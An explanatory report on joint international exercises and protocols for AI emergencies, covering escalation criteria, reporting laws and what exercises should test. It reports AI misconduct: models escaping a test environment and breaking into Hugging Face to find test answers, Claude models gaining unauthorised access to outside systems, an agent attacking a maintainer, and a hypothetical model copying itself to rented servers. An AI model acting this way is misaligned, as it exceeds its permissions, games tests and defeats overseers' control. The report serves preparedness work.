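# Joint international exercises for AI emergencies, and how their lessons change response protocols

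## What is a multilateral emergency exercise, and what counts as an AI emergency?

A multilateral emergency exercise is a planned rehearsal in which several governments respond together to an invented emergency. International organisations and private companies often take part. The organisers usually want both to train the people who would work together in a real emergency and to test whether the arrangements between their countries work. In May 2017, for example, the G20 health ministers worked through an invented health emergency at their meeting in Berlin. Interest in that session led to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *5C Health Emergency Simulation Exercise Manual*, a package for running similar exercises.

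Governments have long rehearsed for disease outbreaks, cyberattacks and nuclear accidents, but AI is a newer subject. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. In December 2025 the think tank The Future Society gathered 36 experts from 12 countries for a closed session in London. Its report, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), summarises ideas that won support there, not a consensus. According to the report, many organisations have plans for AI incidents but often leave them untested, while rehearsal is compulsory and routine in aviation and nuclear safety.

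### The forms an exercise can take

Emergency planners divide exercises into discussion-based ones, in which participants only talk through the response, and operations-based ones, in which they carry out some of it. The World Health Organization's *Simulation Exercise Manual* (WHO, 2017) uses this division, as does a US federal scheme with seven types of exercise.

The least demanding of the seven types is the seminar, which the California Hospital Association's *What is the difference between a tabletop exercise, a drill* describes as an informal discussion to introduce people to a plan. A workshop is similar but must produce something, such as a draft procedure. A game lets participants see the consequences of their decisions. According to *Exercise Types*, Yale New Haven Health's summary of the American scheme, seminars and workshops involve no player action. They may reveal that two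 ministries interpret the same clause differently, but they cannot show how either would apply it in an emergency.

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an emergency that develops in stages, and the participants say what they would do at each stage. WHO allows three to eight hours for it, in an ordinary meeting room. The group discusses one problem at a time and does not use operational systems. Tabletops are good at exposing gaps and overlaps in responsibility, such as when two agencies both say they would take charge, or none does. They cannot show whether a duty officer would answer the phone, or whether a promise to share server logs within an hour would be kept if a lawyer objected.

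According to WHO, the tabletop is also the only type of exercise that doesn't need an existing response plan. This makes it useful to governments that have not yet agreed on anything. It is also a reason to read accounts of international tabletops with some care, because officials from ten countries can spend a day on a scenario without having any agreement to test.

A drill practises one operation, often repeatedly. For example, organisers might ring every country's emergency number at three on a Sunday morning and time how long each takes to answer. This would show whether someone picks up, but not what that person does next. A functional exercise also covers the next steps. Participants use their real communication channels and procedures under time pressure, but move no people or equipment in the field. This tends to reveal delays that nobody mentions in a discussion, such as a decision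 that has to wait for a minister who is on a flight.

Only a full-scale exercise puts people and equipment in the field, so it can show whether a laboratory team arrives with the right kit. According to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, a course page from the US federal emergency agency, it needs more support than any other type of exercise, usually including a large site and close attention to safety. The difference between a functional and a full-scale exercise is probably smaller for AI than for an earthquake, since much of the response would consist of closing accounts and isolating servers. But to learn whether a shutdown works, someone would still have to shut down a running system and disrupt service for its paying customers.

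WHO recommends building up gradually, starting with a tabletop exercise to develop a new plan and make people familiar with it, then running a functional exercise to test it.

### An attack spread over four countries

An AI incident may require more than one government to respond. Suppose a criminal group rents access to an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, and uses it to break into hospital networks abroad. Surgeons there begin to cancel operations. The company that developed the model behind the agent is based in another country, and the model runs in a data centre in yet another.

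The hospitals' government sees the harm first but has no legal power over anything causing it. The developer can close the attackers' account and hand over its records, but it answers to its own government. The authorities where the data centre is located can order the operator to isolate the servers, and only the police where the attackers live can arrest them. If the group had used an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the developer would have no account to close, and isolating the servers would matter much more.

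*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Chinese-linked group known as GTG-1002 used Claude Code, a programming agent from the American company Anthropic, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign. This was an easier case to handle because the company that could see the misuse could also stop it.

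*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder version, in which an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud servers. The paper considers who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers it would need to stop the model. In a pilot, the team rated government capabilities against a range of severe AI scenarios. International joint action ranked at or near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. The ranking is tentative at best, because the team did the rating itself and covered only 13 of 65 capabilities.

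### What the states have to agree beforehand

Governments in the hospital case would need a coordination protocol, which is a written agreement on who tells whom, when, through which channel, and who decides what. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argues that decision-makers have little time in a crisis and should not have to negotiate from scratch. The table lists the parts of such a protocol, with invented terms for the hospital attack.

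| Part | What the states settle | Hospital attack (invented terms) |
|---|---|---|
| Contact points | Which office in each country sends and receives notices at any hour | A duty officer and a deputy in each of the four capitals |
| Escalation threshold | The condition that moves an incident from national to international handling | An AI agent operating from abroad disrupts care in more than one hospital |
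| Deadlines | How soon the first notice goes out, and how often updates follow | First notice within two hours, even if the cause is still unclear |
| Channels | Which line or message system carries the notice, and what replaces it if it fails | An encrypted system separate from the networks under attack |
| Authority to decide | Who may order which action, and who may only ask for it | The developer's government can order the account closed; the hospitals' government can ask |
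| Public statements | Who speaks, and what the governments show each other first | No capital names a culprit before the others have seen the evidence |

Of the six, authority is the one a protocol can do least about by itself. An agreement can name the official who receives a request to isolate servers, but that official can order it only if national law grants the power, which it may not. The Future Society therefore recommends emergency powers with explicit conditions for their use, and warns that doubts about who is in charge waste critical time. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments define these conditions in advance and keep the powers under democratic control. It also recommends diplomatic back-channels, modelled on the Cold War "red phones", and planning what officials will tell the public, to avoid panic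 and misplaced blame.

### One exercise from start to finish

Suppose the four governments have signed this protocol and decide to test it in a tabletop exercise. WHO describes the steps of such an exercise for health emergencies, and little in them is specific to health.

The organisers first write the objectives into a short concept note for all the main parties to sign. A usable objective would be to establish who asks whom to close the attackers' account, and under which law. "Improve cooperation" would be too vague to check. A later functional exercise can test whether the account would really close within six hours. An exercise director then assembles a team that writes the material and runs the exercise but does not play in it.

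Next they write the scenario, the storyline of the emergency, and break it into injects, which are pieces of new information that each prompt a decision. An inject may come on paper, by telephone or as a mock news broadcast, and a schedule sets when each one arrives and who delivers it. The first inject might report that hospital record systems are failing. An hour later, a security firm traces the intrusion to an AI agent on rented servers abroad. Then the developer offers to close the account at once, but warns that this will alert the attackers before the police have found them. Finally, a journalist asks whether a foreign government is behind the attack. Each inject tests a different part of the protocol.

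The facilitator explains the rules, reads out the opening situation and leads the discussion, drawing out quiet participants and settling arguments without supplying answers. The scenario can jump forward by hours or days. Evaluators record what the participants decide and where they get stuck, using criteria that the team chose during planning. They judge the procedures rather than the individuals, which presumably matters a good deal when the individuals represent governments. The facilitator ends the exercise when it has met its objectives, time runs out or something unexpected interrupts it.

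A first debrief, which planners also call a "hot wash", follows immediately, while people still remember what confused them. WHO reserves about a third of the total time for debriefing and tells facilitators to remind everyone that it is the most important part. The official from the data centre's country might admit that she would have waited for a court order, while everyone else had assumed that a telephone call was enough.

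The organisers then write the after-action report, which WHO prefers to call an exercise report. It describes the scenario and what the participants did, compares the results with the objectives and recommends changes. Ideally, it comes with an action plan that gives every corrective action a named owner and a deadline. The findings of a tabletop exercise are based on what people said they would do, which may differ from what they would do in a real emergency.

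WHO's timetable is short, with two or three planning meetings starting four to eight weeks before the exercise, two to five days to prepare the material, a day to set up, a day to run the exercise and a week to report on it. Four governments would probably need longer, because each has to accept a scenario in which its own officials may do badly.

### Joint model testing

In AI policy, "exercise" can also mean joint testing of models. Government bodies that study and test advanced models work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which had "AI Safety Institutes" in its name until members changed it. In its joint testing exercises, specialists from several countries evaluate models and compare their methods. The work may improve the tests that later give warning of a dangerous model. But nobody in these exercises receives news of an emergency,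 calls a foreign contact point or decides whether to shut something down, so a successful round is no evidence that the same countries could handle an emergency together. The Future Society would like the network to move closer to emergency response by helping its members agree on common protocols for sharing information about incidents.

### Incident, emergency and crisis

The most widely discussed definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, human or other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment.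 An event that could plausibly have led to such harm, including a near miss, is an AI hazard. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts near misses as incidents. If a developer stops the agent an hour before it reaches the hospitals, the event is therefore a hazard under the OECD's definition but an incident under the database's. The OECD deliberately left room for such differences. Its *Name it to tame it* states that the aim is to give regulators common reference points while each jurisdiction decides how much to cover.

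Perset and Aranda rank serious incidents above ordinary ones. A serious incident involves a death, serious harm to health, property or rights, or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. They rank AI disasters higher still. An AI disaster disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* gives rough thresholds for a similar category, the AI catastrophe, which would kill at least dozens of people or cause at least billions of dollars of damage.

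These definitions measure the scale of harm, and they work best after the event. On the first morning of the hospital attack, nobody knows whether the disruption is irreversible. The disaster definition comes closest to explaining why a country would call in others, but it depends on the victims' resources, and even a rich country with excellent hospitals would have no power over a foreign data centre.

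An AI emergency is an AI incident serious and fast enough to need urgent action beyond ordinary procedures. Nguyen's 2025 explainer for The Future Society separated AI incidents from emergencies and crises, as Gomez and colleagues note. A hiring program that discriminates for years may cause a serious incident but not an emergency, because a regulator can deal with it through ordinary procedures. A model that has escaped its developer's control may require action before it causes any harm, which is why Gomez and colleagues would escalate such a case immediately.

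"Crisis" is the loosest of the three terms. Wilkinson and colleagues use it for events such as cascading AI failures that freeze financial markets, or autonomous weapons that cross agreed limits. They focus on the political effects of these events, which leave leaders less time to decide and make joint action harder for opponents to block. An emergency that duty officers resolve overnight may never become a crisis in this sense.

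## When would an AI incident call for an international response?

Before the four governments in the hospital case can act together, one of them has to learn that an AI system is involved and tell the others. Laws in the European Union, California and New York require AI companies to report serious incidents to public authorities, which helps a government find out, but these laws do very little to ensure that it tells other governments.

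### What companies have to report

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes AI for hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Developers of these models can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

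*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the code with two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The table combines this comparison with the official text in the European Commission's *Article 73*. New York's start date and California's 15-day limit come from *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article on the news site The Paypers.

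| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The market authority of the member state where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 if someone has died; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Applies in form, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
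| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; other limits for other harms | In force since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Large developers of advanced models | State authorities | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; otherwise 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
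| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of advanced models | State authorities | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Few providers, if any, will have anything to report under Article 73 until the AI Act's rules for classifying systems as high-risk start to apply. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the new timetable. The Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026, but the high-risk classification rules start on 2 December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery.

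The criminals in the hospital case rented a general-purpose agent, which probably would not count as high-risk anyway. The developer's duty would come from Article 55, which the amendment did not delay, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Under the code, the developer would have two days to report a "serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure", while the protocol that the four governments signed allows two hours.

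In an emergency, Article 73 would let a provider send an incomplete report first and the rest later, so it wouldn't have to wait until it understood what went wrong. The provider must investigate without delay, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. A company that wants to patch its system within the hour therefore has a good reason to contact the regulator first.

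### No duty to tell another country

Of these rules, only the EU's require a public authority to pass on reports of incidents. Under Article 73, a national authority must immediately notify the European Commission of any serious incident. The article does not require anyone to notify governments outside the EU, such as those of the UK, the US or China.

Even inside the EU, an incident report may not reach the country where the harm occurred. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for some systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those inside very large online platforms. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), providers of high-risk systems in this group report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office must then inform the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a system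 supplied by a company based in Ireland injures people in Poland, this rule requires the AI Office to inform Ireland but not Poland.

In California and New York, companies report AI incidents to the state, and neither law requires the state to inform a foreign government. Chinese guidance also focuses on companies. Zhang and colleagues describe emergency guidelines from September 2025 that sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. Under these guidelines, providers should monitor their services, respond quickly and review what happened. International agreements require governments to notify others of disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents, but a government that learns of a dangerous AI incident mostly has to decide for itself whether to tell anyone abroad.

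### Eight gates

Gomez and colleagues, from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society, have proposed criteria for deciding when an AI incident calls for an international response. They began with 27 possible considerations from AI regulation, incident databases and the rules of other fields. They kept those that were relevant to the decision, had a precedent elsewhere and could be applied with the information available early on. They dropped the attacker's intent, partly because responders rarely know it at the start.

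An assessor takes the remaining eight criteria in order, as a series of gates. The three possible outcomes are "escalate", meaning the incident requires international coordination; "alert", meaning governments should share information or offer help; and "discard", meaning no international response is necessary.

1. **AI causation.** Did AI help to cause the incident? The assessor records a level of confidence, and discards the incident if AI played no causal part.
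2. **Scope.** Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use? If so, the assessor discards the incident. The team proposes no exclusions of its own.
3. **Immediate escalation.** Has a model helped someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone stolen a model's weights, the parameters that make it work? Has the developer lost control of it? Any of these leads straight to "escalate", even if nobody has yet come to harm.
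4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor judges them together from here on.
5. **Harm.** What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it on a scale of five? Level 4 is severe and Level 5 catastrophic.
6. **Spread across borders.** Does containing the incident require several countries? If it does and the harm has reached Level 4, the outcome is "escalate".
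7. **Irreversible harm across borders.** Does permanent damage in one country affect others? The assessor considers whether responders can contain the incident, regain control, repair the technical systems and undo the effects on society.
8. **Near miss.** Has a narrowly avoided incident exposed a weakness that other systems or countries share? This leads to an "alert".

The third gate departs furthest from current law. The team gives three conditions that together justify acting before harm occurs: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its consequences. Theft of model weights fits these conditions well. The developer may notice within hours, but the thieves will use the model elsewhere, and nobody can recall the copy.

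The paper does not specify who would make the decision at each gate. Developers have most of the early information, but a regulator would have fewer reasons to decide against reporting an incident.

### The test on ten incidents

The team applied the gates to ten documented incidents. For each, they considered whether the framework would have led to escalation, at which gate, and on what evidence at different times. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change.

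| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group used Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
| Thousands of users created sexualised deepfakes with the chatbot Grok | Escalate |
| Researchers opened an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm, including reported deaths | Escalate |
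| A coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use ricin, with no confirmed role for AI | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence paid for influence campaigns with AI-generated news | Escalate |
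| A network of more than 280 websites planted Russian propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |

The deepfake case shows how the gates work. Users acting independently made sexualised images of people, some of them minors, without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The first gate is hard to apply because nobody can establish for a single image whether the harm would have happened without AI. The team let the case through, and no exclusion applies at the second gate. Nobody had built a weapon, stolen weights or lost control of a model, so the third gate does not decide the case. At the fourth, the assessor treats the images as one incident because they share a root cause. A single image might score Level 2 or 3 for severity, but the team argues that millions reach Level 4 or 5. Combined with the spread across borders, that makes the outcome "escalate".

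The team's scores don't quite support this. When they compared the deepfakes with the detailed description of each level, the case reached Level 3 in several categories of harm but Level 4 in none, and the framework has no way to combine categories. On a strict reading, the outcome should have been an alert. The psychological harm case has the same problem. The team blames the severity scale, which has no good place for distress or loss of dignity, and points out that regulators plainly treated both cases as severe. The team may be right, but two of the five escalations still depended on judgement that went against the written rule.

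Other results are also debatable. The espionage case led to immediate escalation, although a cyberattack is not obviously one of the three triggers at that gate. The coding agent case led only to an alert, although loss of developer control is a trigger and nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. Fuller definitions in a companion paper may settle both points. The objection to the ricin result is harder to dismiss. The case ended at the first gate because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, but a government might need a foreign developer's records to find out.

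The same team chose the ten cases, built the framework and judged the results. They had no independent list of incidents that deserved escalation, so the test cannot show how often the framework would miss such incidents or raise false alarms. They accept that other assessors might decide differently, and recommend tabletop exercises with several kinds of participants. No government had adopted the criteria or taken part, so the trial tested a proposal on paper rather than a procedure agreed between states.

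### How a serious incident can escape notice

In what is probably the more useful half of the paper, Gomez and colleagues compared their gates with two existing laws, the EU AI Act and SB 53, as they stood in April 2026, and found four design patterns that would cause authorities to miss incidents.

The most serious problem for emergencies is that both laws usually require a report only after harm has occurred. As the team reads SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The only exception they found is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. In other cases, the developer can see the danger but not the harm that results, and the people who see that harm may not know about the theft.

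Both laws also treat incidents one at a time, which would hide a case like the deepfakes, where many small incidents add up to a large one. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) handles this better by requiring financial firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause before judging their severity.

Some thresholds are also very hard to apply under pressure. One category of serious incident in the AI Act is an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", which an engineer can't identify by checking a server log. As Gomez and Machado read SB 53 in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, an incident has to kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. That threshold is clear but leaves a large gap below it. DORA uses several lower thresholds, such as an effect on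 100,000 clients, a duration of more than 24 hours or an impact in two member states. Gomez and Machado suggest agreeing on measurable stand-ins for the vaguer legal terms before an incident occurs.

Their post, which summarises a separate paper on the design of the criteria, covers only these three patterns. Gomez and colleagues add a fourth: both laws apply to distinct events, and so miss harms that have no beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Such a harm is present in many countries every week, so it would trigger escalation either constantly or never.

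The proposed remedy comes from banking, where firms accept a certain level of fraud and escalate when losses exceed it. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal rise in the rate or severity of a harm. This seems sensible but is some way off, because companies would first have to define the harms in the same way and then monitor them continuously, and a few developers still hold most of the data. Most harms of this kind also fall to ordinary regulators, and would become emergencies only if the rate suddenly jumped, perhaps after a faulty update.

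Even with better thresholds, the information needed to apply them would be spread across different groups. Developers see most hazards first but, as Gomez and colleagues point out, have the least incentive to report them. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the pattern in the Russian influence campaigns, which even full access to every developer's data would not have revealed. An international channel that connected only AI companies and their regulators would have missed it.

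### How many countries have cross-border arrangements

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) reported that 7 of 24 countries had "relatively stable arrangements" for notifying other countries of AI risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. Fourteen had such arrangements for taking part in international bodies and standards work, and only six had them for reporting incidents at home.

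The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in China. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme behind the study. The writing group came mainly from Chinese institutions, and contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and experts from Europe and elsewhere. The 24 countries rated include China, the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Brazil. The researchers therefore rated the home government of most of the writers, but they published their criteria and did not rank countries.

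They searched public sources, with a cut-off of 31 August 2026, for 130 facts about each country, such as whether it had a law on a certain point, and grouped these under 22 indicators. They then gave each country one of five grades per indicator and counted the top two as relatively stable. To count as relatively stable on the cross-border indicator, a country needed to have joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since the start of 2024. It also needed either an agreement with another country to share information on AI risks or a safety notice issued jointly with a foreign institution. The highest grade required all three.

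A country could therefore be counted among the seven without having a contact point, a deadline or an escalation threshold for AI emergencies, so the figure doesn't show how many countries have a coordination protocol. The researchers looked for exercises in the reports of regional cybersecurity networks, among other places, so a cyber drill in which the attackers used AI would presumably count. The study may also have missed some countries, since governments keep some arrangements secret and the researchers treated missing public evidence as a "no". They chose the countries partly because information about them was available, and warn against applying the results to others.

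### Who would receive the notice?

Most proposals would extend existing arrangements. The Future Society proposes that the international network of AI testing institutes agree on common protocols for sharing information about incidents. Its proposal has the advantage that the members already work together and understand the models. But testing models doesn't require round-the-clock staffing, so to handle emergencies the institutes would need people on duty at night and a quick route to whoever in their government can give orders.

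In its study, the World Internet Conference recommends connecting national systems without merging them. Countries would use the same basic fields in their incident reports, covering what happened, which systems were involved, and the type and severity of the harm. They would share near misses and agree on what stays confidential. For emergencies, they would name specialist contact points, settle escalation criteria and response deadlines, and hold joint exercises. The conference suggests starting with small pilots. Its recommendations cover much of what a coordination protocol needs, but they leave the hard choices, such as the actual deadlines, to governments.

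Gomez and Machado focus on the data needed to detect an incident. Recognising a pattern across several companies' products requires seeing reports from all of them, which in turn requires shared definitions, compatible formats and agreements on access. They also want links set up in advance with the institutions that already look for hostile campaigns. A working system would need both their proposal, to help governments notice an incident, and the contact points, to help them act on it.

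A new organisation might eventually take on part of this work. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body. The World Internet Conference describes the organisation's purposes in general terms, such as promoting beneficial, safe and fair AI development, and does not mention receiving incident notices, running an emergency line or organising exercises. The chair of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, held in Shanghai at the same time, went further and called for early warning, emergency response and "necessary international crisis-management mechanisms", but the chair's statement did not assign these tasks to the new organisation.

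## What would a joint exercise for an AI emergency have to test?

A joint exercise would have to test the whole response to an AI emergency, because a delay at one step holds up the others. Governments have to notify other countries early on. They then have to work out what the system is doing, agree on the cause, stop the system, inform the public and decide when to switch services back on.

An incident in July 2026 offers real examples of several problems that an exercise should include. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that it had stopped an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI disclosed five days later that models it was testing had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face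 to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face contained the attack itself, so the case does not show how governments would cooperate.

### What a response plan should contain

A joint exercise can only test procedures that already exist. In 2025, RAND, an American research organisation, published several papers on planning for the loss of control over an AI system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose system, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. The paper found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in developers' safety frameworks.

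They recommend that governments and developers first agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Developers should write escalation procedures, rehearse them regularly and prepare containment measures they can apply quickly and adapt. Governments should consider compulsory reporting and should protect employees who want to raise an alarm. An exercise could test those protections by having the first warning come from a worried engineer instead of the company's management.

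*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports what players asked for in four runs of a tabletop exercise, in which they advised an American president on a massive cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents. The exercise rehearsed one government's decisions, not a procedure agreed between states. The players wanted a detailed plan, written beforehand, for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. They also wanted secure communications, backups for critical infrastructure and experts who could analyse an unfamiliar model quickly. Many of those experts work for private AI companies, so a plan would need to settle how a government can call on them at short notice.

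*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out the usual order of emergency plans: detection, verification, response and recovery. During the response, responders first contain the system and then remove the threat. In an international emergency, these steps break down into smaller tasks, and different countries and companies have what is needed for each.

### Detecting, classifying and notifying

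An exercise that opens by announcing an AI attack doesn't test detection, which can take months. In late July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026).

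Organisers can test detection by giving each participant only part of the evidence. A developer might see that a test agent has stopped reporting, while a port abroad sees an intrusion from rented servers. If both treat what they see as a routine fault and nobody compares the evidence, the response never begins.

Participants must then decide what kind of emergency they have. In *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, published by Open Forum, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler point out that Australia defines a cyber incident as one affecting the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. An AI system that guides someone through making a biological weapon affects none of these. Officials who handle the case as a cyber incident may therefore put the wrong minister in charge and call the wrong experts.

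Governments may also disagree about severity. The Institute for Security and Technology put the Hugging Face breach at Level 2 on a warning scale that runs to Level 5, but under the criteria of Gomez and colleagues, a developer's loss of control over a model leads directly to international escalation. Given the same facts, two governments using these systems could respond differently, with one calling its neighbours while the other continued monitoring. Organisers should have each state rate the event alone before any discussion, because otherwise the most confident delegation will probably determine everyone's rating.

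The exercise has to test whether the first state to learn of an incident will notify the others before it understands the cause. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is a reasonable model for a first notice. Without naming a culprit, the company described what the intruder had reached, said it was still checking for effects on customers' data, and reported no evidence of tampering with public models.

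The notice must also reach an office that can act on it. In the United States, neither the Bureau of Industry and Security nor the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a mandate to collect compulsory incident reports, according to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026). In California, reports of imminent danger are due within 24 hours and can go to a law enforcement or public safety agency, according to the law as published on Counsel Stack. That agency may not know whom to call in Seoul or Paris. The Hugging Face breach did not trigger California's reporting rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

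*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require developers to explain, before releasing a model, why it does not threaten national security, and to report within 24 hours any event that weakens a claim in that explanation. Organisers could test such a rule by simulating an event that disproves a claim but hurts nobody.

In real cases, outsiders often cannot tell how late a notice was. OpenAI filed an EU incident report about agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, but the European Commission would not say when the company filed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. In an exercise, an evaluator can record when the notice was given.

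### Finding out what happened

Private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures, as Wilkinson and colleagues point out. Participants in an exercise should therefore have to request specific records, such as the agent's instructions, the accounts it used and the number of copies still running. The developer might agree to give these to its own government but forbid it from sharing them. It would be much better to discover this in an exercise than during an emergency, when another government needs the records.

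The EU's Code of Practice lists much of what a report should contain, including a timeline, the chain of events and the root cause. After the first report, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the code requires updates only every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Those intervals suit an investigation, but governments trying to stop an attack over a weekend would need their own, much shorter schedule.

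Participants should also receive conflicting accounts. OpenAI described a break-in using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, while Hugging Face traced the initial access to a malicious dataset. The accounts also differed in detail, and in late July Fortune (2026) compared a 23-page report from Hugging Face with a seven-point update from OpenAI. If each participant accepts the version from the company it knows best, states may try to block different routes of attack.

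This is one reason to have someone other than the developer assess the model. OpenAI (2026) says it brought in the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine the models' behaviour, and the security company CrowdStrike to help check what the models had done. METR said its review would be brief and cover specific questions, and would not fully investigate the root cause. Government AI institutes could do this work in an emergency, but Wilkinson and colleagues argue that they would need formal crisis mandates and funding.

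The obstacles may be mundane. When Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because the logs contained attack commands. Its team had to switch to an open-weight model on its own servers. A discussion would probably not have revealed this problem, but a functional exercise could if an institute's staff had to log in and analyse realistic sample records with the tools they would use in an emergency.

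Attribution, or identifying who or what caused the incident, affects almost every later decision. The players in the exercise by Smith and colleagues favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. An exercise should leave the cause uncertain for a while and include evidence that points to the wrong culprit. Participants can fail by accusing another government too early, or by doing nothing until they are certain. A useful task is to list the actions that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as preserving logs and protecting other likely targets.

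### Stopping the system

Grundy and Sadler list several ways to respond, including restricting access to a model, changing its settings, pausing or rolling back a service, isolating affected systems and working with the companies that supply computing power. For each one, the exercise should establish who can order it, under which law, and what else would stop working. Participants might agree to suspend a service and then find that none of them has the power to do it, or they might suspend it and cut off a hospital that depends on it.

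Some governments may need new laws before they can respond fully to an AI emergency. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommends that the UK create emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. An exercise could compare what officials would do with and without these powers.

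Gruetzemacher argues that the response should also depend on the type of failure. When automated systems interact badly by accident, an automatic cut-off that resets quickly may be enough, much as stock exchanges halt trading. If a system is actively working against its operators, responders need measures they can authorise and step up deliberately. A joint exercise should check whether officials in one country would mistake another country's automatic cut-off for an attack or a second failure.

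None of these measures recalls copies of an open-weight model. Somani and colleagues warn that such models are also harder to monitor, because people can use and modify them with little oversight. For these models, the exercise should test what states can still do. Hosting sites could stop offering the model, cloud companies could act against customers who misuse it, and likely victims could fix the weaknesses it exploits. It would be a bad sign if participants spent their time asking the developer to switch off a model it no longer controls, or if they imposed a ban so broad that it also stopped defenders from using open-weight models, which Hugging Face needed for its own investigation.

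### Informing the public and restoring services

Governments will have to speak publicly while the cause is still unclear, so the exercise should test whether they can agree on a few facts and on who announces them. It should also include false information. Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, describes a warning from the Alan Turing Institute that people increasingly use AI tools after major incidents to spread disinformation and incite violence. Organisers could play a fabricated recording of a minister blaming a neighbouring country. If the minister needs six hours to deny it, or the two governments give different explanations, the public will have little reason to trust either government.

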